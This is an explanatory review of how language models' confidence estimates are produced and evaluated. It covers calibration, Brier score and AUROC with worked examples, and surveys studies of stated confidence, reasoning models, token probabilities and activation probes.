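# Confidence estimates in AI reasoning systems: accuracy, cost in time, and whether models can say they do not know

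## What a confidence estimate is and how its quality is measured

A confidence estimate is a number from 0 to 1 that accompanies an answer and represents the probability that the answer is correct. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write equally fluently whether or not they have learned the relevant fact, so the tone of an answer is a poor guide to its truth. Researchers therefore try to get a separate number by asking the model for one, computing one from its internal activity, or comparing several of its answers to the same question. The methods for judging these numbers are older than language models. One standard measure, the Brier score, comes from a 1950 article on weather forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review*.

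In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and all three got it wrong. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer), gave the title as "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and placed the work at Harvard in 2005. Kalai finished his dissertation in 2001, under a different title. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. In OpenAI's post about the same research, *Why language models hallucinate*, a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

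A confidence estimate can help a reader decide whether to check an answer, provided the estimate is accurate. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows two wrong answers from a small Llama model, one given before it was trained to state its confidence accurately and one after. Before training, the model named Randy Newman as the composer of "Glad to Be Unhappy", which Richard Rodgers composed, and gave a confidence of 0.9. After training, it wrote that Spanish Town became Jamaica's capital in 1704, where the reference answer is 1534, and gave a confidence of 0.05. A reader who sees 0.05 knows to check the answer, but the 0.9 is arguably worse than no number because it gives the reader a reason to trust a wrong answer.

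### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. A decoding rule then picks one token to add to the text, and the process repeats. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) separate these two stages in *The Origins of Stochasticity* because each adds its own variability. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so one model can give different answers to the same question.

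Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$\Pr(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = t_1 \times t_2 \times \cdots \times t_n$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. This is the probability that the model writes exactly that string, which can differ greatly from the probability that the string is true. For example, a model may split its probability between "Cambridge" and "It is in Cambridge", which mean the same thing, or give a high probability to a common misconception.

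A reasoning model produces its intermediate steps, the reasoning trace, by the same token-by-token process. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) includes a trace from a smaller version of R1 answering where in Britain the Fitzwilliam Museum is. The trace first mentions London, because of the British Museum, and then Cambridge. It also mentions Oxford but rules it out, since the Oxford museum it names is the Ashmolean. The final line gives the correct answer, Cambridge, with a confidence of 95%.

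Software that receives a confidence estimate can show it to the user, or abstain, which means withholding the answer when the estimate falls below some threshold. It can also use more computing on the question, for example by letting the model reason longer, drawing further answers or searching for a document. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, which concerns one specific answer and guides whether to accept it, from uncertainty, which concerns the spread over all possible answers and guides abstention and the use of tools.

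### Calibration and discrimination

For a reader to rely on a confidence estimate of 80%, about 80% of the answers given that estimate must be correct. A rule for when a model should abstain depends instead on right answers receiving higher estimates than wrong ones.

Readers need a model's confidence estimates to be calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for every confidence value *p* it uses, a fraction *p* of the answers given that confidence are correct. The definition applies to sets of answers, so a single answer can't be called miscalibrated. For example, a calibrated model should get one in ten of its 90% answers wrong. The abstention rule depends on discrimination, which is the tendency of right answers to rank above wrong ones.

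A model's confidence estimates can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. An abstention rule based on these estimates must either accept every answer or reject every answer. The model's calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. If it answered only 40% of a harder set correctly and still attached 0.7 to every answer, the same model would be overconfident by 30 points.

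### Three measures, worked through on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. It gives six of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and five of those are right. It gives the other four a confidence of 0.4, and two of those are right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, usually called bins. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

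$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B*ₘ is the *m*-th group and *N* is the number of answers. The 0.9 group has an accuracy of 5/6, or 0.833, so its gap is 0.067. The 0.4 group has an accuracy of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08.

The Brier score does without groups. It averages the squared distance between each confidence *p*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

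$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The five right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 0.4, the two right answers contribute 0.36 each and the two wrong ones 0.16 each. The sum is 1.90, and dividing it by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.19.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone:

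$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(\text{confidence of a random right answer} > \text{confidence of a random wrong answer})$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet. If you draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence, AUROC is the probability that you win. By convention, ties count as half a win (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026). For example, seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. Suppose the right answer has the higher confidence in ten pairs (0.9 against 0.4), the two are tied in nine, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in two. The AUROC is then (10 + 4.5)/21, or 0.69.

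These values mean more beside those of other estimates for the same ten answers:

| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to six answers, 0.4 to four | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 to all ten | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 to the same six, 0.89 to the same four | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

The constant 0.7 has the best ECE of the three, although it is useless for picking out errors. With the first set of numbers, a system that abstains below 0.5 raises its accuracy from 70% to 83% but discards two right answers. The third set gives the same selection with a threshold of 0.9, but its numbers would badly mislead anyone who took them literally.

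The Brier score responds to both properties. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right, a model that reports *p* can expect a score of

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a measure with this feature a proper scoring rule, and the feature is also why some developers use the Brier score as a training reward. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. For the first row of the table the calibration term adds 0.007. The resolution term, a credit for sorting answers into groups with different accuracy, subtracts 0.027. The remaining 0.21 depends only on the share of right answers. Because of that last term, Brier scores from question sets of different difficulty are hard to compare. A useful yardstick is 0.25, the score of a model that writes 0.5 every time. In the tests of Yoon,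 Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off scored 0.403 on a set of factual questions of which it answered 51% correctly. Confidence figures from a coin toss's worth of information would have done better.

A weakness of ECE is that it depends on how answers are grouped. If all ten answers are put in one group, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.70, so the ECE falls from 0.08 to zero, though no answer or confidence has changed. Small groups can instead add error. Six answers at 0.9 can never be exactly 90% right, so even a well-calibrated model would show an error here. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice of groups. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use ten equal intervals plus an eleventh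 for a confidence of exactly 1, while *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* replaces groups with a smoothing method. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

ECE also doesn't show the direction of an error. In the example, the 0.9 group is overconfident and the 0.4 group is underconfident, but each adds 0.04 to the ECE. Michael and colleagues therefore also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence. For the ten answers in the example, this difference is zero because the two groups' errors cancel. A plot of accuracy against confidence for each group shows the direction of each error without letting them cancel.

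AUROC can also make a model's confidence estimates look better than they are. On one set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a better Brier score than its non-reasoning sibling GLM-4 (0.216 against 0.256) but a worse AUROC (0.633 against 0.681). They traced such reversals to the answer format. Overconfident models tended to give 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and to choose the nearest option and give 85% when it was not. Both confidence levels were too high, but the difference between them ranked answers fairly well, much as in the third row of the table.

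Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. This is right when a person reads the number, but less convincing when a system uses it to abstain automatically. Someone with a set of checked answers could correct the calibration in the third row, at least for similar questions, by relabelling 0.99 as 0.83 and 0.89 as 0.5, but no relabelling can make a constant 0.7 separate right answers from wrong ones.

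All three measures require each answer to be marked right or wrong. This is easy for arithmetic but hard for a page of prose that is partly true, so most published figures are for short answers. Most also come from outside the companies that build the models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration figures.

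### Why an answer is uncertain

A confidence of 0.5 can have quite different causes, and none of these measures distinguishes them, though the remedy depends on the cause.

Uncertainty that comes from chance is called aleatoric. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss, for which no further data would improve on a forecast of 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more knowledge would reduce it. Michael and colleagues built a test in which chance sets a known limit on accuracy. Models guess the age at which a person will die, given only the person's sex and an age already reached, and state how likely the guess is to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. According to US life tables, the best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 53.8% of the time, with an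 average confidence of 53.4%. Claude Haiku 3 succeeded almost as often, at 53.0%, but its average confidence was 79.8%. Newer models have replaced both, but the comparison shows that a model can be calibrated even about outcomes that nobody can know in advance.

A model may lack knowledge because it never learned a particular fact. Kalai and colleagues asked another DeepSeek model, V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A search or further training could supply such a fact.

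In other cases the question itself is incomplete. Guo and colleagues asked their model when England last won the World Cup, with 1966 as the reference answer. That is correct for men's football, but England's men won the rugby World Cup in 2003 and the cricket World Cup in 2019. Knowing more about sport would not help a model tell which one the questioner meant. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class this kind of ambiguity as irreducible, along with chance. That label fits a model that must answer from the text alone, but a model that could ask the user which sport they meant could resolve the ambiguity. Ou and colleagues treat gaps in the input as a separate source of uncertainty, and find the division into reducible and irreducible uncertainty too crude for language models.

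One way to tell an ambiguous question from a missing fact is to clarify the question and see whether the model's answers converge. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tried this on two older models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. Clarification reduced uncertainty most for the questions the method had labelled ambiguous and least for those it had attributed to missing knowledge. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous query when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when their task is to answer. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

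A model can also answer wrongly when it has all the information it needs. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists and added one fact that ruled out one of them. When choosing between the two names, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had error rates from 2.5% to 37%. Many of the errors occurred even though the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. In an everyday example from the paper, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to be there too. Neither a search nor a clarifying question would give the model any information it lacked.

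## Confidence that the model states in words

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for one. This takes a single response and works with commercial models whose makers do not share the internal probabilities.

### Ways of asking

Researchers usually ask for the model's confidence in the same prompt as the question. For example, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for an answer letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. A model can also give a verbal grade such as "almost certain", but researchers then need a rule for turning phrases into numbers. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option in their multiple-choice tests. The probabilities did not always add up to 1, so the researchers divided each by the total.

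More elaborate requests for confidence seem to do little to improve reasoning models' calibration. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked four such models to state a confidence for each step of a solution, or to list five guesses with a probability for each. On average, neither method gave clearly better calibration than a plain request. The scale used to state confidence also matters little. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, asked eight models for percentages and then for probabilities between 0 and 1 on six tasks. The ECE changed by less than 0.05 in 45 of the 48 comparisons.

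A model can also be asked for its confidence before it answers. *Position* (2026) calls this question-conditioned calibration. The model estimates how well it will do on a question, and researchers compare the estimate with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. Such an estimate could help a system decide whether to send the question to a stronger model. When asked after answering, the model rates that particular answer and can take its own reasoning into account.

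### Why the number may not reflect the computation

A model writes its confidence in the same way as the rest of its text, one token at a time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, express this as

$$c \sim \pi(c \mid x, r, a)$$

where the model π draws the confidence *c* given the question *x*, the reasoning trace *r* and the answer *a*. Nothing in this step forces *c* to equal the probability that *a* is right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, and not how often they are right when they do. That goes too far as a general claim, since the stated numbers often do carry information about correctness. But only measurement can show how much they carry for a given model and task.

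Models often round their stated confidence, as people do, which is one sign of imitation. In one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, and GPT-4o and three other chat models gave only such multiples. The share was 61.1% for reasoning models and less than 1% for the token probabilities that the researchers could obtain. Rounding to the nearest 5% does little harm in itself, because it moves a number by at most 2.5 points.

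A bigger problem is that the stated confidences cluster near the top of the scale. Wang and colleagues drew ten responses per question from each of three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers had high confidence, as did most right ones. If most errors and most correct answers have the same confidence of 0.95, an abstention rule can't filter out most of the errors without also rejecting most of the correct answers.

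### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, which means they committed to a set of analyses in advance. They tested five models marketed as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and six chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). Newer models have since replaced all eleven.

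Overall, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap varied greatly between question sets, as these averages over the eleven models show:

| Question set | Task | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school test | 59% | 84% |
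| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a given answer is right | 52% | 69% |

The overall gap therefore depends on the mix of questions. A simple average of the six rows gives 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, but the models would have been underconfident on a test with only science and reading questions.

Individual models also differed. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% right with an average confidence of 98%. OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on the reading questions, where it got 98% right with an average confidence of 76%. The logic figures deserve the least weight because the researchers kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the original 230.

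### LifeEval and the hard-easy effect

In most tests a researcher sees only whether an answer was right. LifeEval, the age-at-death test from the previous section, supplies the actual probability. Write *a* for the age that the person has already reached, *k* for the model's guess and *r* for the margin of error, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from US actuarial tables, which list for each sex the chance *q*ᵢ that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age:

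$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i, \qquad S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

Here *S*ᵢ is the chance of surviving from age *a* to age *i*. In an invented example, the death rates at ages 98, 99 and 100 are 30%, 33% and 36%. A guess that a man aged 98 will die at 99, with a margin of one year, is then right with probability 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.33 + 0.70 × 0.67 × 0.36, or about 0.70.

This design lets the researchers vary a question's difficulty without changing anything else about it. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, while confidence rose by only 46. On a straight line through these two results, confidence equals the true probability at about 66%.

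Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s. They call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour an explanation by regression to the mean, which doesn't require vanity or a wish to please. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. Accuracy on the hardest questions is far below average, and a noisy estimate tends to be too high because it falls closer to the average. The same noise makes the estimate too low on the easiest questions.

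Even a calibrated model can show this effect. The model in the earlier example, which gives 0.7 to every answer, is overconfident on the harder half of the questions and underconfident on the easier half. The effect alone is therefore weak evidence of a defect. LifeEval provides stronger evidence because its questions include the margin of error, so the model has the information it would need to adjust its confidence. Claude Haiku 3 hardly adjusted. Its overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every point of added difficulty, as it would if its confidence had stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence rose by 0.05 points for every point of added difficulty.

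Reasoning models did much better on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for chat models. The correlation between their confidence and the true probability was 0.94, against 0.48 for chat models. Part of the advantage may come from memory, since the actuarial tables are public. Using another model as a judge, the researchers found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one response and still had an ECE of 0.040, less than half that of the best chat model.

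The division into reasoning and chat models is also loose. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 count as reasoning models but got fewer than half of the logic puzzles right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model and got 97%. In every test except HaluEval, the prompts also required the chat models to write a short explanation before stating their confidence, so LifeEval does not compare reasoning with no reasoning.

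*The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) describes a related pattern as a version of unskilled people's tendency to overrate themselves. In 24,000 trials with four models, Kimi K2 was right only 23.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.726, which implies an average confidence of about 96% if it was overconfident throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best calibrated. But a comparison of four models can't show that low skill causes overconfidence. Any model that states high confidence regardless of the question will look most overconfident where it is least accurate.

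### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

Zeng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing models that share the same base and differ in later training. They compared ordinary instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to imitate reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. They also tested models that had gone on from distillation to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and receives a reward for correct ones. The table gives results for the larger models, with 32 billion parameters, on AIME (competition mathematics) and SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen to be difficult):

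| Training | AIME correct | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |

Much of the fall in ECE on mathematics comes from higher accuracy, so the gain in self-knowledge is smaller than it appears. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives about 85% for the instruction-trained model, 90% for the distilled one and 70% for the one with reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore improved calibration by raising accuracy closer to the model's already high confidence. Reinforcement learning seems to have lowered the confidence itself, and the higher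 AUROC suggests that the model also separated its right and wrong answers better. None of this training improved AUROC on SimpleQA, but on FreshQA, a second factual test, AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.769 with distillation and to 0.789 with reinforcement learning.

The reasoning models also declined to answer far less often. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, the instruction-trained 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unattempted, compared with 76 for the distilled model and 63 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, they were right less than 4% of the time. Zeng and colleagues conclude that small reasoning models may have become worse at recognising the limits of their knowledge. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 also declined less often than DeepSeek-V3 (81 questions against 480), but it was more accurate and its ECE on SimpleQA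 was lower (0.324 against 0.515).

Mei and colleagues tested how accuracy and calibration change when the same model reasons for longer. They ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort on five question sets. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more. Calibration improved on average across the five sets.

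Their main conclusion is nevertheless that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. It rests largely on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, where ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the average confidence, so the models became more confident in their persistent errors. That matters to a user who encounters one of those errors, but it does not show that calibration got worse overall, because a model that becomes more accurate should also become more confident.

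The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, reasoning improved calibration on the science questions in GPQA but, for most models, not on the factual questions in SimpleQA. This is probably because further reasoning can expose a mistake in a calculation but can't supply a date the model never learned. It may even produce a plausible argument for a guess.

The accuracy of stated confidence depends on more than the task. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solved a problem. The later estimate was often better, but on logic problems, where reasoning ought to help, Claude's was worse, with ECE rising from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC falling from 0.767 to 0.695. More effort seems to bring diminishing returns. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low effort,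 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort, and the last two differ by less than the variation between runs.

### Asking the model to check itself

Mei and colleagues also tried self-inspection, in which they gave a model's reasoning trace to the same model in a new session and asked for its confidence in the original answer. In one example, a model had answered with 75% confidence that the artist Jasper Johns gave Richard Serra a commission in 1961. The correct year was 1969. When the model was asked to find flaws in the trace, it identified a reliance on biographical guesswork, and its confidence fell to 20%.

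A neutral request to think about the reasoning trace slightly worsened average calibration, while a request to look for flaws improved it, most of all on SimpleQA. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 benefited, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. On one chemistry question, Claude had chosen a wrong option with 90% confidence. Under all three versions of the request, it approved its own reasoning and raised its confidence to 95%.

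Zeng and colleagues got similarly mixed results when they asked models to rate an answer in a second turn. This lowered the ECE of the instruction-trained 32-billion-parameter model on AIME from 0.752 to 0.289, but raised the ECE of DeepSeek-R1 on SimpleQA from 0.324 to 0.551. Self-inspection is therefore worth testing on each model before anyone relies on it.

### Whether the words match internal signals

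A model could state its confidence faithfully and still be wrong about the world, if its internal state was equally mistaken. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, therefore compared the wording of reasoning traces with internal signals instead of with correct answers. A judge model scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways: from token probabilities, from token probabilities combined with hidden activations, and from how often the model wrote a consistent step when they resampled it ten times. A step's faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between its decisiveness *D* and its internal confidence *C*:

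$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

Training on reasoning traces made this match worse. On graduate-level questions, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters had an average decisiveness of 0.96. A version trained on two million traces wrote about ten times as much, with more hesitation and self-correction. Its decisiveness was only 0.58, but its internal confidence, by the measure that includes hidden activations, barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.93. Frequent use of words like "wait" and "maybe" in a trace is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain such a model is. Prompts that made the wording of non-reasoning models more faithful had almost no effect on reasoning models.

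This result concerns phrases in the trace rather than a final percentage, and it depends on how internal confidence is measured. The rank correlation between the decisiveness of a whole trace and its internal confidence was 0.63 when the researchers used token probabilities, but only 0.10 when they used resampling. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single internal signal of uncertainty to put into words. If so, a stated confidence can match one measure but not another. Similarly, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

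### Models released in 2026

Some newer models state their confidence accurately. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private questions on spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103. Opus 4.6 was right on 76% of the questions, so stating 76% confidence every time would have scored 0.18. One human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the worst score, 0.367. Most of its estimates were either close to 25% or above 80%.

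Models from later in the year also differ. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models that answer questions from source material, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. The developers of both models have since released newer versions.

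Comparing average confidence between models can also mislead. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify the answer written by a teenager. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The models' average confidence differed reliably, so on this unusual task stated confidence was a better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was right.

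The largest errors come from problems at the edge of what a model can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its average stated probability was 61.7%, but it succeeded on only 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.09 that a constant forecast of 10% would have scored. The selection method probably adds to the gap, because a model that picks the problems with its highest estimates will tend to pick those where the estimate is too high. This is regression to the mean again, and it would happen in any system that lets a model choose tasks by stated confidence.

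## Confidence read from token probabilities and internal activations

A language model computes its token probabilities by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, from each layer of its network to the next. Researchers can estimate confidence from the probabilities or the activations without asking the model how certain it is. Services that return only text give no access to these numbers, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

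Two of the main methods come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which the AI company Anthropic studied its own models. In one method, the model judges whether its answer is true. The other predicts from the question alone whether the model will know the answer.

### The probability of the answer

The simplest estimate is the average log-probability of the answer's *n* tokens:

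$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log t_i$$

Without averaging, a long answer would score lower than a short one merely because its probability is the product of more numbers below 1. For the three-token answer in the first section, the product is 0.36, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.71 per token. Both figures depend on the answer's wording as well as the claim it makes.

Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token and the model could not split its probability between paraphrases. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of these questions. It did worse when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", which it chose too rarely.

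Versions of these models further trained on human feedback, as chatbots are, were badly calibrated, but a temperature adjustment largely fixed this on three tests. This adjustment raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two options and the researchers' *T* of 2.5, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.76. The researchers warned that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that no such adjustment could repair.

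In reasoning models, the probability of the final answer barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on factual questions. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested Qwen3-14B and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model on three sets of factual questions. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.59 for Qwen and 0.52 for Ministral. Qwen got 26% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.695, which implies an average probability of about 95%. This is probably because the model's reasoning has usually reached an answer before the model writes the final one, so the model gives those tokens a high probability whether or not the answer is correct.

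### Asking whether the answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues used the probability of a single token to estimate a model's confidence in its answers to open questions. The model answers a question. The researchers then show it the question and its proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and take the probability of "(A)" as the confidence estimate, which they call P(True). Unlike the probability of the answer itself, P(True) doesn't fall when a fact can be worded in many ways.

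Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to stay close to 50%. Twenty examples improved the calibration considerably but did less to help P(True) rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, mostly on questions with short answers. For example, the model is asked whether "James Monroe" is the correct answer for the third US president after seeing a list of answers in which Thomas Jefferson appears twice.

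Models of every size judged the answers of smaller models more accurately than their own. All self-evaluation has this weakness, because whatever led a model to give a wrong answer can also lead it to rate that answer as plausible on review.

### Predicting success from the question alone

The second method from the 2022 study estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each trivia question, counted how many were right, and trained the model with an extra output to predict that share from the question. They then tested it on other tasks. A second version also trained on arithmetic, story completion and code, but not on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems told as short stories:

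| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Ranking transferred to new tasks better than calibration did. On arithmetic, the version trained on trivia had a high AUROC but a Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.042 for the version trained on all four tasks. On story completion, the trivia-trained version had a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always estimating 0.5.

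Such a predictor may only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each predicted its own successes only slightly better than the other's.

Later researchers have mostly left the model unchanged and trained only a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. This is much cheaper. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest possible probes. They averaged the activations at the end of the question over all questions that the model went on to answer correctly (μ₁), and did the same for those it got wrong (μ₀). A new question with activations *h* gets the score

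$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_1-\mu_0$$

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score ranks questions but is not itself a probability. As few as 160 trivia questions were enough for a usable probe. On questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, it ranked answers better than the models' stated confidence did. It also beat a classifier that used only the text of the question, although that classifier had done slightly better on trivia itself. The probe therefore carried some information about the particular model, beyond the general difficulty of the question.

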